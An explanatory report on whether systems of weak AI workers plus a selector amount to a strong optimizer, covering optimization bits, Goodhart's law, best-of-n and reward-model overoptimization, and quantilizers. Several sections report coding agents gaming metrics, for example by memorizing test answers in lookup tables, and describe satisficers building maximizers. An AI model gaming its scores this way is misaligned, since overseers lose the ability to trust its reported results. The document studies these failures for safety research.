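# Whether a system built from weakly optimizing components is itself a strong optimizer

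## What weak and strong optimization mean

In AI safety research, optimization means pushing outcomes into a set that would be rare without the push. A strong optimizer reliably brings about outcomes that are very rare by a single criterion. A weak or mild optimizer settles for an ordinary good result and does not search for extreme ones. Much of the worry about advanced AI concerns strong optimizers, because a small mistake in the criterion can do great harm once a powerful system pursues it. One family of safety proposals therefore tries to avoid building them. In these proposals, many AI workers share a hard job, usually research, and each takes one small bounded step without pushing hard towards any outcome. Something still has to choose among the steps, put them in order, discard some, and perhaps train new workers on the rest. That process may be a strong optimizer even if no worker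 is one.

Suppose a laboratory wants a language model to train faster and gives the job to a thousand AI assistants. Each assistant receives the current training code, makes one modest change, runs one short test, reports how long training took, and stops. It never finds out whether its change was kept. A ten-line script keeps the change if training got faster and passes the code to the next assistant. After a month, the code may well be better than anything an assistant or one of the laboratory's engineers could have written in one attempt, even though each assistant made only one modest change and the script only compared two numbers. In this report, the assistants are the parts, the script is the selector, and the entire project is the whole. A selector is whatever chooses among outputs, such as a score, a vote, a human reviewer, or a market.

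Real systems already work roughly this way. In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding employees, described an experiment in which an AI coding agent worked for two days on the training code of a small language model. Kahn (2026) reports in *The Karpathy Loop* that the agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 changes that improved training time. The same changes sped up a larger model's training by 11%. The agent had one file to edit, one metric to improve and a fixed time limit for each experiment. Karpathy's set-up differs from the imaginary laboratory in that a single agent learned from earlier results and chose what to try next.

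Evolutionary program search comes closer. In the typical version, which *AgenticEvolve* (Peng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) tries to improve on, a language model writes each candidate program in a single request, working from parent programs and their scores. This is about as small and modest as a step can get. Successful candidates become parents in turn. Such searches typically need thousands of evaluations, according to *ShinkaEvolve* (2025), which describes a system of the same type that needs fewer.

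### Counting the push in bits

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed a way to say how hard a process pushes in two blog posts, *Optimization* (2008) and *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). The measure needs a ranking of outcomes from worst to best, and a baseline, which is the distribution of outcomes before any selection. Take the outcome that actually occurred, and let p be the probability that the baseline would do at least as well on the same ranking. The optimization in bits is then

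log2(1/p).

An outcome that the baseline matches or beats 1 time in 1,024 scores 10 bits, because 1,024 is 2¹⁰. Each further bit halves that probability, so 20 bits is about one in a million. The worst possible outcome scores 0 bits, and a median one scores 1, since the baseline does at least as well half the time.

The number of bits depends on the baseline. In Karpathy's 700 experiments, 20 changes succeeded, or 1 in 35, so a successful change represents about 5 bits relative to the agent's own proposals. This estimate is rough because later proposals started from better code. If the baseline is instead random keystrokes in the 630 lines of Python that the agent was editing, the same change represents far more bits, because nearly all random keystrokes would break the program. Yudkowsky noticed that people switch baselines without meaning to when they give little credit for a solution they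 find obvious, no matter how hard a chimpanzee would find it.

Peng and colleagues' system shows the baseline changing in practice. Its persistent agents run experiments on a candidate program between evaluations, and it reached the older methods' final quality with far fewer evaluations. Programs of that quality are rare among proposals generated by a single request, but less rare among proposals from agents that experiment first.

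A system can look like a weak optimizer when its results are compared with the output of its own capable parts, and like a strong one when they are compared with what would have happened if nobody had built it. The parts' unselected output is the right baseline for measuring what combining them adds, but the world without the system is probably the better baseline for judging how dangerous the result is.

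The choice of ranking matters just as much. Code that trains unusually fast may be only average for readability, and would then score about 1 bit on a ranking by readability. Choosing the ranking after seeing the outcome can also inflate the score. Any particular sequence of 30 coin flips has a probability of 1 in 2^30, so an observer who decides afterwards that the sequence was the goal can credit the coin with 30 bits. Yudkowsky's remedy was to infer the preferences from some of the evidence and then use them to predict the rest in advance. The chess computer Deep Blue passes this check because an onlooker could predict its victory far more easily than its moves.

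Some commenters on the posts objected that the measure leaves out effort. One wrote that without a count of trials, time or resources, the best algorithm will usually be exhaustive search. That is true, and Yudkowsky treated efficiency separately, defining intelligence as optimization divided by the resources used, which is why he called evolution stupid by human standards. Leaving effort out is the right choice for a system made of weak parts, because the outcome affects the world however inefficiently the system reached it. A thousand assistants and a script may waste most of their work and still reach an outcome as rare as one that a brilliant engineer would reach in an afternoon.

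### When the ranking is slightly wrong

A rare outcome can be good, such as a cure for a disease. But a selector can seldom rank outputs by what people want, so it usually ranks them by a proxy, a measurable stand-in. Goodhart's law is the observation that a proxy becomes a worse guide to what people want as selection on it grows stronger.

Suppose the laboratory now wants a model that answers new questions well, and its script scores each version on a fixed set of test questions. Among ordinary edits, a higher score nearly always means a better model, so keeping the best of a handful does no harm. But one possible edit is a lookup table of the answers to the test questions, which gets a perfect score and is useless for anything else. A script that tries ten edits will hardly ever come across this table, but one that tries a million may, and will keep it because nothing else scores as high.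 Smaller errors have the same effect. Every score is part quality and part error, so the version with the top score will, on average, have an error in its favour. This error grows with the number of candidates, at a rate that depends on how the errors are distributed.

The lookup table is a realistic example. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) lists *lookup-table memorization* by coding agents among the earlier findings it reviews, and people who scaled up Karpathy's loop named Goodhart risk on the validation metric (the score on held-back data) as its central vulnerability. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) describes the same problem in a production research loop and calls it metric fixation. The team tried reporting several metrics to the agent, explaining why each one mattered to later users, and having people check the work between runs. These changes made the problem less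 severe, but the agent still never questioned its metric. *DeltaML-Bench* (2026), which tests machine-learning agents on real research repositories, records cases of specification gaming (meeting the letter of a score without doing the work it stands for), but the researchers detected none in some configurations. They warned against treating that as a general safety guarantee, which seems right, since a log can look the same whether gaming went undetected or never happened.

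### Painting one car pink

If hard selection on a flawed proxy is the danger, the natural response is to select less hard. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, used painting cars pink as an example of a task that should stay limited. An AI that can paint cars pink should not turn everything within its reach into pink-painted cars. Mild optimization is the property that would prevent this. A mild optimizer asked to paint one car pink would paint it and stop, rather than keep working for tiny improvements in its score.

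Giving the AI a modest goal does not produce this behaviour. If its score is 1 when at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise, the AI can always find a reason to do more, because it is never quite certain that it has succeeded. It prefers a plan with a 0.9999 chance of a pink car to one with a 0.999 chance, and it has reason to make more cars pink in case it is mistaken about the first. A satisficer accepts any plan that is good enough, such as one with at least a 0.95 chance of success, while a maximizer looks for the best plan. But the satisficer's rule also permits a plan with a 0.99999999 chance, so it lacks anything like the upper limit that mildness needs.

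In *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, Stuart Armstrong (2011) used this gap to make an argument about self-modification. Armstrong reasoned that the expected value of a utility U is at least as high with a U-maximizer as with a U-satisficer, because the maximizer always makes the best decision and the satisficer sometimes does not. So if a satisficer can rewrite itself, an easy way to meet its target is to become a maximizer and let the maximizer work out the details.

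In one reader's example, a satisficer can meet its target only by rewriting itself as a maximizer. The satisficer is on a game show and needs an expected 9 paperclips. If it loses a coin toss, it gets 8. If it wins, the host offers it 9, then 10 if it turns down the 9. A satisficer will accept the 9, so before the toss it can expect ½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5, which is below its target. A maximizer would turn down the 9 and take the 10, so it can expect ½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9.

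Other readers objected that a satisficer already above its threshold has no reason to change. They also pointed out that an agent which settles its whole strategy beforehand could plan to refuse the 9 without rewriting anything. Armstrong took that as support, since such a satisficer behaves like a maximizer already; the reply was that it does so only when the target requires it. "Want" in Armstrong's title is probably too strong. What survives the objections is a weaker claim, that nothing in the satisficing rule forbids building a maximizer, whether out of oneself or as a helper that goes on working after its maker is content. For a system made of parts, the weaker claim is enough. An assistant whose instructions call for a good-enough piece of code may hand back a few lines that launch an exhaustive search. (A quantilizer, which picks at random from the top fraction of ordinary actions,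 is an attempt at a rule with less room for this.)

Yudkowsky therefore added a rule to mild optimization that counts the optimizing done by any helper or subsystem an agent creates towards the agent's own total. Under this rule, an agent that gets a car painted by building a second AI that optimizes hard is not optimizing mildly, however little effort the building took. The rule is hard to apply in borderline cases. Someone who installs a thermostat has also created something that forces part of the world into a narrow state, and nobody has drawn a sharp line between a thermostat and a full subordinate agent. The rule also covers only what an agent creates. In the laboratory, no assistant created the script or the other assistants, so each one passes when assessed separately, and the optimization shows up only when the system is assessed as a whole.

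### Three questions to ask of any whole

The accounting rule specifies what to add up, but not when the total makes the system a strong optimizer. A workable test is to ask how far the whole system narrows the range of outcomes, whether its choices serve a single criterion, and whether it finds another route when something blocks the first.

Bits measure narrowing, which has to be checked case by case because repetition does not guarantee it. In *AutoResearch at Production Scale*, a single agent that could rewrite code stalled at 1.10 times the hand-tuned result however many iterations it ran, and an agent that could change only settings never beat the hand-tuned result. Narrowing alone is also not enough to make something a strong optimizer in the sense that worries people. The AI researcher Daniel Filan gives the example of a bottle cap, which keeps water molecules in a tiny part of the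 space they could occupy. By a naive count this is a great deal of optimization, but bottle caps are not a cause for concern.

A common criterion makes separate choices add up. If ten reviewers each keep the results they happen to like, one reviewer's gains may undo another's, and a lot of selecting moves the project in no consistent direction. In the extreme case, the choices form a cycle. In evolution, gene variant A can beat B, B can beat C, and C can beat A, and *Optimization* does not count a system going round such a loop as optimizing at all. Outsiders can easily confuse such a cycle with the pursuit of a stable goal. A commenter imagined a prisoner whose jailer offers food, water or a good book every few hours. The prisoner's choice keeps changing, yet it may always serve the same interest. In the laboratory, one line of the script sets the criterion. If that line is changed from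 training time to memory use, the thousand assistants work exactly as before, but toward a different goal.

The question about blocked routes comes from Alex Flint, who was dissatisfied with definitions based only on how improbable a result is. *The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) defines an optimizing system as one that tends towards a small set of target configurations from a broad range of starting points, and continues to do so when something disturbs it. His plainest example is builders at work on a house, who will replace any walls that are removed overnight. A ball in a valley also ends up at the bottom from wherever it starts, but a barrier across the slope will stop it. If the valley also contains a robot whose goal is to get the ball down, the robot can lift it over the barrier. Flint treated the difference between the ball alone and the ball with the robot as one of degree.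 The bottle cap does not meet his definition at all, because a molecule that gets out has no tendency to go back in.

The laboratory would cope fairly well with obstacles. If someone forbids changes to one section of the code, the script will keep whatever works in the others, without anyone planning this or any assistant needing to know of the ban. But deleting the script stops everything. Flint pointed out the same weakness in the robot, which can deal with many obstacles in the valley but not with a few flipped bits in its own memory. He contrasted it with a tree, which has no separate part that does the optimizing and can grow a new trunk from the stump. A project that keeps its selector in many places would be more like the tree, and harder to switch off.

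### The same transistors, a different answer

The weakness of a system's parts doesn't settle any of the three questions, as a computer shows. A transistor lets current through or blocks it, depending on the voltage at its input, and doesn't rank or pursue anything. When a machine made of transistors runs a strong chess program, it steers games into the small set of positions that count as wins, judges every move by that one standard, and finds another attack when its opponent closes off the first. If the same machine runs a program that prints random digits, the answer to all three questions is no. The transistors are identical in both cases, and only their current arrangement, the program, differs. Looking for the transistor that wins the games doesn't help either. Flint compared such a search to asking whether the fuel pump is what really moves a car, which assumes that a single part is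 responsible.

This proves only that strong wholes can come from weak parts, not that they usually do. Billiard balls are also simple parts, but a table of them never becomes an optimizing system, since a nudge to one ball changes where they all come to rest. Chess machines exist because engineers arranged the transistors carefully, so one could credit the optimization to the engineers. *Measuring Optimization Power* gives the good reply that Deep Blue's programmers did their work once, while the machine had to optimize each game afresh. Similarly, whoever writes the laboratory's script does a few minutes of work once, and the project goes on narrowing outcomes for as long as it runs.

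The better objection is that an AI assistant, unlike a transistor, can notice that something is wrong and decline to take the next step. This could restrain the larger system, but only if the selection process counts a refusal as evidence of a problem. A script that keeps whatever trains faster will discard the refusal along with the other failed experiments.

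## Choosing the best of many weak outputs

The simplest way to combine weak components is to run them in parallel and keep the best output. Suppose the laboratory's script gives the same starting code to a thousand assistants, times all the results and keeps the fastest version. This is best-of-n selection, which draws n outputs from an unchanged generator (here, the assistant model), ranks them by a score and keeps the top one. With n = 1, the result is a single draw from the baseline.

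All the optimization in this procedure comes from the draws and the score. Each assistant works exactly as it would if it were the only one, and its transcript doesn't reveal how many others there were. If the laboratory raises n from a thousand to a million, the winner gets faster even though no assistant has changed. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) treats selection as one of three ways to optimize a language-model system, alongside changing its weights and rewriting its prompts. Wahi points out that an optimizer can exploit a flaw in a score without representing the flaw anywhere, because keeping whatever scores highest may be enough.

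### Ten bits for a thousand draws

The strength of best-of-n selection can be measured by the winner's rank, where an output's rank u is the share of the generator's outputs that score below it. A single draw is equally likely to have any rank between 0 and 1, so all n draws rank below a given u with probability uⁿ. The winner's rank therefore has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, which concentrates near 1 as n grows, and its average is n/(n + 1). A fresh draw does at least as well as a typical winner about 1 time in n + 1, so one round of selection provides about log2 n bits of optimization.

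Machine-learning papers usually express the push as a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far selection moves the distribution of outputs away from the baseline. For each output that selection returns, take the natural logarithm of how many times likelier selection has made it, and then average. In this case that means averaging ln(n·uⁿ⁻¹) over the winners. The average of ln u over winners is −1/n, so the divergence is

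ln n − (n − 1)/n

nats. (A nat is the counterpart of a bit for natural logarithms, and equals about 1.44 bits.) The formula is exact if no two outputs tie. With ties it becomes an upper bound, since a tie leaves part of the choice to chance.

Neither measure shows how much better the winner is, which depends on how widely the outputs vary in quality. If quality is normally distributed, the last column below gives the winner's expected quality in standard deviations above the average output.

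| Draws (n) | Bits (log2 n) | Divergence (nats) | Expected best (standard deviations) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 3.3 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 6.6 | 3.6 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 5.9 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 19.9 | 12.8 | 4.9 |

So if the training times under the assistants' changes have a standard deviation of 1%, the best of a thousand changes is about 3.2% faster than the average one, and the best of a million is only 4.9% faster.

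Growth is this slow because a new draw helps only if it beats all the earlier ones. After n draws, the next one sets a record with probability 1/(n + 1). In a normal distribution, the records also improve by smaller margins, because the chance of a draw more than x standard deviations above the mean falls roughly as e^(−x²/2). Reaching x therefore takes about e^(x²/2) draws, so the best of n draws is near √(2 ln n) standard deviations above the mean. Going from a thousand draws to a million adds 1.6 standard deviations, and going to a billion adds about 1.2 more.

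This is partly because the normal distribution has a thin tail. Choosing the best of n outputs applies log2 n bits of selection whatever the distribution of quality. But if quality is so uneven that one research idea in a thousand is worth more than the other 999 together, choosing the best of a thousand, which is about ten bits of selection, improves the result far more than it would under a normal distribution.

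### When part of the score is error

Suppose the score is the sum of real value and an independent error, both normally distributed. For this case, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the real share of the apparent gain as the variance of the value divided by the sum of the two variances. If the variances are equal, half of the gain is real.

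If the laboratory picks the highest-scoring of a thousand draws, and value and error each have a standard deviation of 1, the winner's score will on average be about 4.6 above the mean, but its real value will be only about 2.3 above. Selecting with an error-free score would give a real value of 3.2, and the laboratory would need about 250,000 draws to match that with the noisy score. Error of this kind makes selection less efficient, but the winner's real value still rises on average with the number of draws.

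Error in the score can be worse when it is heavy-tailed, meaning that its extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential decay. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved that if the error is independent of real value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average real value of outputs scoring above a threshold returns to the baseline average as the threshold rises. If the error is independent and light-tailed, and real value has no upper limit, that average grows without limit instead.

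The tails matter because an output can reach an extreme score in two ways, by being extremely good or by being ordinary with an extreme error. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, work out which explanation wins when real value has a ceiling:

- With normal errors, each further unit of error is much less probable than the one before. An extreme score is then strong evidence of high value, and best-of-n approaches the ceiling.
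- With Laplace errors, whose probability falls by a constant factor per unit, the evidence stops getting stronger at some point. Real value levels off above the baseline average.
- With heavy-tailed errors, a further unit of error costs almost nothing in probability. An extreme score is hardly evidence of anything, and real value returns to the baseline average.

The lookup table of test answers is a cruder version of the same failure. Suppose one output in 10,000 is such a table, which outranks everything else but is worth no more than an average output. All other outputs have normally distributed quality and are scored with perfect accuracy. The expected real gain is the expected best of n outputs multiplied by the chance that none of them is a table. This is 2.5 standard deviations at n = 100, 2.9 at n = 1,000, 1.4 at n = 10,000, and practically nothing at n = 100,000. A laboratory that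 tested its script only up to 1,000 draws would see steady improvement.

Gui and colleagues prove in general that a defect confined to the top fraction δ of the scores hardly affects best-of-n until n reaches about 1/δ. Good results at small n are therefore weak evidence about performance at large n. So is a score's average accuracy over all outputs, which is the usual way to grade it.

All of this assumes that errors are independent of value, which Kwa and colleagues say seems not to hold in practice. Dependence can do more damage than heavy tails. If a score is noisiest on the worst outputs, best-of-n can do worse than a random pick even with normally distributed errors, because the highest-scoring outputs are mostly bad ones with lucky scores. In one of Gui and colleagues' simulations of this kind, selection eventually did harm even though the score's ranking accuracy was 0.83.

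### Gold scores and proxy scores

Measuring any of this requires knowing the real value of the outputs. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI studied reward models, which are trained on human comparisons to predict which of two answers people would prefer. Paying people to judge enough answers would have cost too much, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead of people. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of them. They then optimized against each proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

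They optimized in two ways. One was best-of-n selection. The other was reinforcement learning, which adjusts the generator itself so that high-scoring answers become likelier. In both cases the gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score went on rising. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they fitted these curves for the gold score relative to unselected answers:

best-of-n: R = d(α − β·d)

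reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β·log d)

Here α and β are constants that depend on the proxy's size and training data. For best-of-n, the researchers chose the curve after seeing data up to n = 1,000, then tested it by running the experiment up to n = 60,000, and the prediction held.

The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. Because d grows only as the square root of ln n, the number of draws it takes to return to zero depends heavily on where the peak is. If real quality peaks at 4 draws, it is back to the unselected level at about 34. If it peaks at 1,000 draws, it gets back there at about 50 billion. Gao and colleagues attributed the shortfall in α to ordinary error that wastes draws, and β mostly to selecting answers unlike any the proxy was trained on. Larger proxies had smaller β.

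Reinforcement learning needed far more divergence than best-of-n to get the same effect, so the same number of nats can mean different amounts of optimization in different methods. Best-of-n stays close to the generator, whereas reinforcement learning can drift in directions unrelated to the score. According to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train a model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model.

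The 2022 experiment left out two things that matter for stronger systems. The gold model was a stand-in for human judgment, so the results did not measure the gap between what labellers approve and what people want. The models were also too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and Gao and colleagues warned that the curves might no longer hold once models could.

### Later experiments on learned scores

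Four years on, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, repeated the design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 8,192 draws. They wanted to know how far the data behind a score limits what selection can achieve with it. In their theory, the real gain grows at most as

√(min(log M, K)),

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the allowed divergence from the baseline. Since the divergence of best-of-n is roughly ln n − 1, the number of draws worth making grows at most about in proportion to the number of comparisons. Past that point, the score contains no more information for selection to use. Data is a slow remedy, too. They raised M from 600 to 300,000, and this 500-fold increase raises √(log M) by only 40%.

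The measured gains fitted the formula closely. For the smallest proxy, the formula explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gain, while a curve growing as √M explained 80.3%. But log M explained 99.0%, and fitted slightly better than the formula when the labels were noisy. The experiment is good evidence that gains grow very slowly with data, though the results for the smallest proxy barely distinguish the square root of a logarithm from a logarithm. For the larger proxies, the square root of the logarithm fitted better.

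Those gold scores still came from a model, but on mathematics and programming tasks researchers can check answers against the truth. The results on these tasks vary considerably. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) had a small language model answer questions from three test sets and used a learned reward model to pick among its answers. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at 512 draws. On BIG-Bench Hard, a harder set of reasoning problems, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%.

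Their remedy lowers the score of unusual answers. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers, and use its prediction error as a penalty, since a large error is a sign that an answer is atypical. Subtracting this penalty from the reward model's score gave 81.1% on GSM8K at 512 draws, close to its peak of 82.6%. On BIG-Bench Hard, picking the answer with the smallest penalty, without using the reward model's score, gave 22.1% at 512 draws, much better than picking the highest-scoring answer.

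Gui and colleagues found less trouble. They tested 13 learned reward models on five tasks from a public collection with 32 answers per question. In six of the 65 combinations, all on the same set of programming problems, the top-scoring eighth of answers were worse than average. For one reward model, the best number of draws was 2. For three others it was 1, so any selection did harm, and choosing the best of 32 lost between 8 and 17 percentage points of correctness. One of the three was Starling-7B, apparently the same reward model whose scores had looked light-tailed when Kwa and colleagues tested it. The two results need not conflict, because light tails protect selection only if the errors are independent of quality, and on these problems wrong programs outnumbered right ones among the highest scores.

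A separate experiment in the same paper shows that a small change in a reward model's input can make its score unsafe to select on. Four reward models chose among up to 256 answers to each mathematics problem. When they received both question and answer, none produced a statistically supported decline in accuracy. When one of them, Tulu, received only the answer, accuracy peaked at 4 draws and had dropped by 6 percentage points at 256. Hiding the question while keeping the usual format did not reproduce the drop, so the change in format may have caused it.

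These results make any universal safe value of n doubtful. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook-style survey, puts the point at which errors in the reward model dominate between 64 and 256 draws. That range may work as a rule of thumb, but several of the combinations above were already past their peak at 2 draws, and others were still improving at 256. Hadi Khalaf and colleagues had already shown in 2025, in an analysis that Wahi summarizes, that quality can improve steadily, rise and then fall, decline immediately, or even fall and then rise. Checking how good the top-scoring outputs really are, and capping n where they get worse, is a better plan than setting a fixed limit. When Gui and colleagues tried this on held-out data, the cap gained about 9 percentage points on the six bad combinations and under 1 point on average over all 65.

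### Sixty-eight open problems

When the score is almost never wrong, the only drawback of selection is its expense, and its results are limited by the supply of good outputs. Mathematics comes closest to this condition, because a program can check a finished proof written in Lean, a programming language for proofs, with very little room for error. Epoch AI, a research organization that runs AI benchmarks, used Lean checking to test AI systems on open problems from the mathematician Paul Erdős's collection. Thomas Bloom, who maintains the collection, chose 68 problems that he thought were significant and difficult, all unsolved as of August 2026.

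Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports results for five AI models, each given one attempt per problem with a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems, and the other four models solved none. Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts, with larger budgets and varying set-ups. Across all attempts, it solved 5 problems at least once. The attempts cost over $220,000 in total, about eleven times the roughly $20,000 spent on the fixed-budget run.

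If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, at least one of n independent attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At p = 0.1, fifty attempts are almost certain to include a success. Astra solved Erdős problem 74 in all six attempts and problem 126 in all four, so repetition added nothing there. It solved problems 548 and 571 once in three attempts each, and the historic problem 1 twice in four. All 172 attempts at another 56 problems failed, which is compatible with a success rate of 1 in 100 per attempt or 1 in a million.

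The totals don't show clearly how much of the improvement came from repeated draws. Every solution to the three additional problems cost more than $300, so the original budget would have ruled them all out. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom) reports that Astra solved problem 1 during the main run, but the solution was disqualified because it cost $405. The run had metered Astra at another model's prices, which were about half Astra's own, and the researchers corrected for this afterwards. The paper correctly concludes that "spending more finds more", but longer attempts probably contributed at least as much as additional ones. The attempts are also not weak components in any ordinary sense, because an agent that works on a proof for up to three days, checking its drafts as it goes, has done plenty of selecting before it submits anything.

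By 29 October 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved by anyone, many of them in a release of over 700 proofs by OpenAI. The 17 include twelve that Astra had failed to solve in Epoch AI's first rounds two months earlier. Adamczewski and Bloom complain that earlier announcements gave a numerator without a denominator. Without knowing how many failures lie behind the successes, nobody can tell whether they came from a better generator or a larger n.

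### Whether one round is enough to matter

Twenty bits of selection from a million draws seems weak, and there is a good argument that one round of selection cannot turn weak parts into a strong optimizer. An output with probability p on a single draw appears among n draws with probability at most n·p. Best-of-n can therefore make no output more than n times as likely as it is on a single draw, however bad the scoring rule is. If an assistant writes code that would wreck the laboratory's servers once in a billion attempts, a best-of-1,000 script will select such code with probability at most one in a million per run. A quantilizer that picks at random from the top thousandth of outputs offers the same guarantee.

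The limit applies to good outputs as well. A design 50 bits beyond the assistants' ordinary work would take about 10¹⁵ draws to find. If the generator produces good outputs this rarely, a single round of selection is too weak to matter, and the 56 unsolved problems may be examples of this.

A coarse score can also keep selection weak. Suppose half of all outputs pass a test and the script cannot distinguish one pass from another. Even after a million draws, it can only pick a random passing output, which is 1 bit of selection. In general, a score that gives its top grade to a fraction q of outputs can supply at most log2(1/q) bits, however many draws there are. Someone who wants mild selection could deliberately set an easy pass mark, which makes best-of-n very similar to a quantilizer. But coarseness only helps if the top grade is common. The Lean checker also has just two grades, yet a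 pass on an open problem can represent many bits because so few outputs pass.

The guarantee also depends on how often the generator itself produces bad outputs. A limit of a thousandfold increase is reassuring when the bad output has a probability of one in a billion, but not when it is one in 10,000, as with the lookup table, where a thousand draws find it about 10% of the time. The number of runs matters too. At one dangerous selection per million runs, a laboratory that runs its script a million times a year should expect about one a year. And since the bits count from the generator's baseline, even ten of them can have a large effect if the assistants are very capable.

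The argument's main weakness is that the factor of n applies only to a single round. If the laboratory runs best-of-1,000 ten times, starting each round from the last round's winner, it uses 10,000 draws and gets about 100 bits, provided the gains add up. Getting 100 bits in a single round would take about 10³⁰ draws.

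## How small choices add up along a chain of steps

When each round of selection starts from the previous round's winner, the total gain depends mostly on how many selections the script makes.

Suppose a project has 100 steps, and each step adds an independent random amount to the project's quality, drawn from a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Without selection, the finished project's quality has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of √100 = 10, so about 95% of unselected projects end up between −20 and +20.

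Now the laboratory asks ten assistants for a contribution at every step and keeps the best. The best of ten standard normal draws averages 1.54, so 100 steps, which take 1,000 draws, bring the project to about +154, or 15 baseline standard deviations. If the laboratory instead runs 1,000 separate projects to the end and keeps the best one, it uses 100 times as many draws (100,000) and gets about a fifth of the gain (+32, or 3 standard deviations).

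An unselected project reaches +154 about once in 10⁵³ attempts, so a laboratory that chose only among finished projects would need roughly that many projects to reach it. On Yudkowsky's measure, the stepwise project represents about 176 bits of optimization, and the best of 1,000 finished projects represents about 10.

Ten options at each of 100 steps make 10¹⁰⁰ possible projects. Because the steps' contributions add up, taking the best option at each step produces the best of these projects without the laboratory having to build the others.

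The size of the steps matters as much as the number of assistants. Suppose the laboratory always pays for ten assistants' work, or 1,000 draws, and changes only how often it compares them:

| The laboratory keeps the best of ten | Rounds of selection | Expected total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| only at the end | 1 | +15 |
| after every 25 steps | 4 | +31 |
| after every 4 steps | 25 | +77 |
| after every step | 100 | +154 |

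The combined effect of the choices grows with the square root of the number of rounds. Cutting a job into smaller pieces keeps each piece modest but gives the selector more chances to choose, which allows stronger selection. A safety plan that relies on small steps therefore has to control the selector as well.

### When steps are hard to score or get in each other's way

The example assumes that the laboratory can score each step when an assistant takes it, that the scores add up, and that they all measure progress toward the same goal. Real research often violates the first assumption, because nobody can tell at the time whether reading a certain paper or dropping a certain hypothesis was a good move. If the value of a step becomes clear only after 24 more, the second row of the table applies. If it becomes clear only at the end, the laboratory has no scores to use in choosing each step.

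Gains also tend to shrink as the easy improvements run out. If the spread among the ten options narrows by 5% at every step, the total is about +31 instead of +154. But unselected projects also vary less, with a standard deviation of 3.2, so the selected project is still between 9 and 10 standard deviations above their average. A result that high would be extremely improbable without selection.

Steps that interfere with one another are a bigger obstacle. The change that scores best now may rule out a much better one later, and a script that accepts only immediate improvements will get stuck. This may be why the production research loop stalled at 1.10 times the hand-tuned result, however long it ran.

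### When the step score is only partly right

Suppose the step score and what the laboratory really wants are jointly normal with correlation ρ. The expected real gain is ρ times the gain in the score, which comes to +77 for the project if ρ = 0.5 and +15 if ρ = 0.1. The scores sum to +154 in both cases, so the laboratory's log will look equally good.

Even +15 is as much as the laboratory would gain by judging ten finished projects with a perfectly accurate score, so a poor score that the script applies a hundred times can match a perfect one that it applies once.

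Within a single step, choosing the best of ten is also less likely than stronger selection to exploit flaws in a learned score. Learned scores tend to fail on extreme outputs, and the best of ten is never very extreme, so each step keeps the script in the range where the score is a fair guide. After 100 steps, though, the project is 15 standard deviations from anything the laboratory had when it checked the score, and a correlation measured on ordinary projects may not hold there.

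Splitting the draws into small rounds also doesn't make rare flaws less likely to appear. A thousand draws are equally likely to include a lookup table of the test answers whether they are made in one round or in 100 rounds of ten. Once the lookup table was selected in a chain, every later assistant would start from it, and no legitimate change could score higher.

If the criteria at the different steps are unrelated to the laboratory's goal, the expected gain toward that goal is zero. The script still selects strongly at every step, but the project drifts. Suppose ten reviewers judge ten steps each, each by a different, unrelated standard. Over the whole project, the score on each standard rises by about 15, or 1.5 baseline standard deviations, which is not unusual.

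Reviewers who disagree can still share a bias. Suppose each reviewer's standard has a correlation of 0.3 with a common taste, perhaps for results that look impressive, and the standards have nothing else in common. The project then moves about +46 towards the common taste, which nobody chose as the aim, and only about +28 by any single reviewer's standard. A shared bias is a realistic worry when the reviewers are copies of one model, or models with similar training.

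### Picking at random from the top tenth

Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer as a way to get useful selection without extreme actions. Her abstract, quoted in MIRI's *New paper* (2015), gives the example of a maximizer that tries to make money on the stock market regardless of whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer starts from a baseline distribution of actions, such as the trades that ordinary traders make, ranks them by expected profit, and picks at random from the top fraction q.

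With q = 0.1, every action in the top tenth becomes ten times as likely as under the baseline, and every other action becomes impossible. A harm with baseline probability p therefore has a probability of at most p/q. The same reasoning shows that, for any cost that is never negative, the expected cost of the chosen action is at most 1/q times the baseline's expected cost. *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* (Gillen, 2023) restates the proof for a wider class of rules. Nobody has to know what the cost is, as long as ordinary behaviour seldom incurs it.

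The wiki article *Mild optimization* explains the rule as a way of playing against an adversary. The adversary may make some outcomes arbitrarily bad, provided that ordinary behaviour stays reasonably safe on average. Its best move is to ruin outcomes that are rare under ordinary behaviour, since these add little to the average harm. An agent that expects this will spread its choice over many good outcomes rather than rely on one rare outcome.

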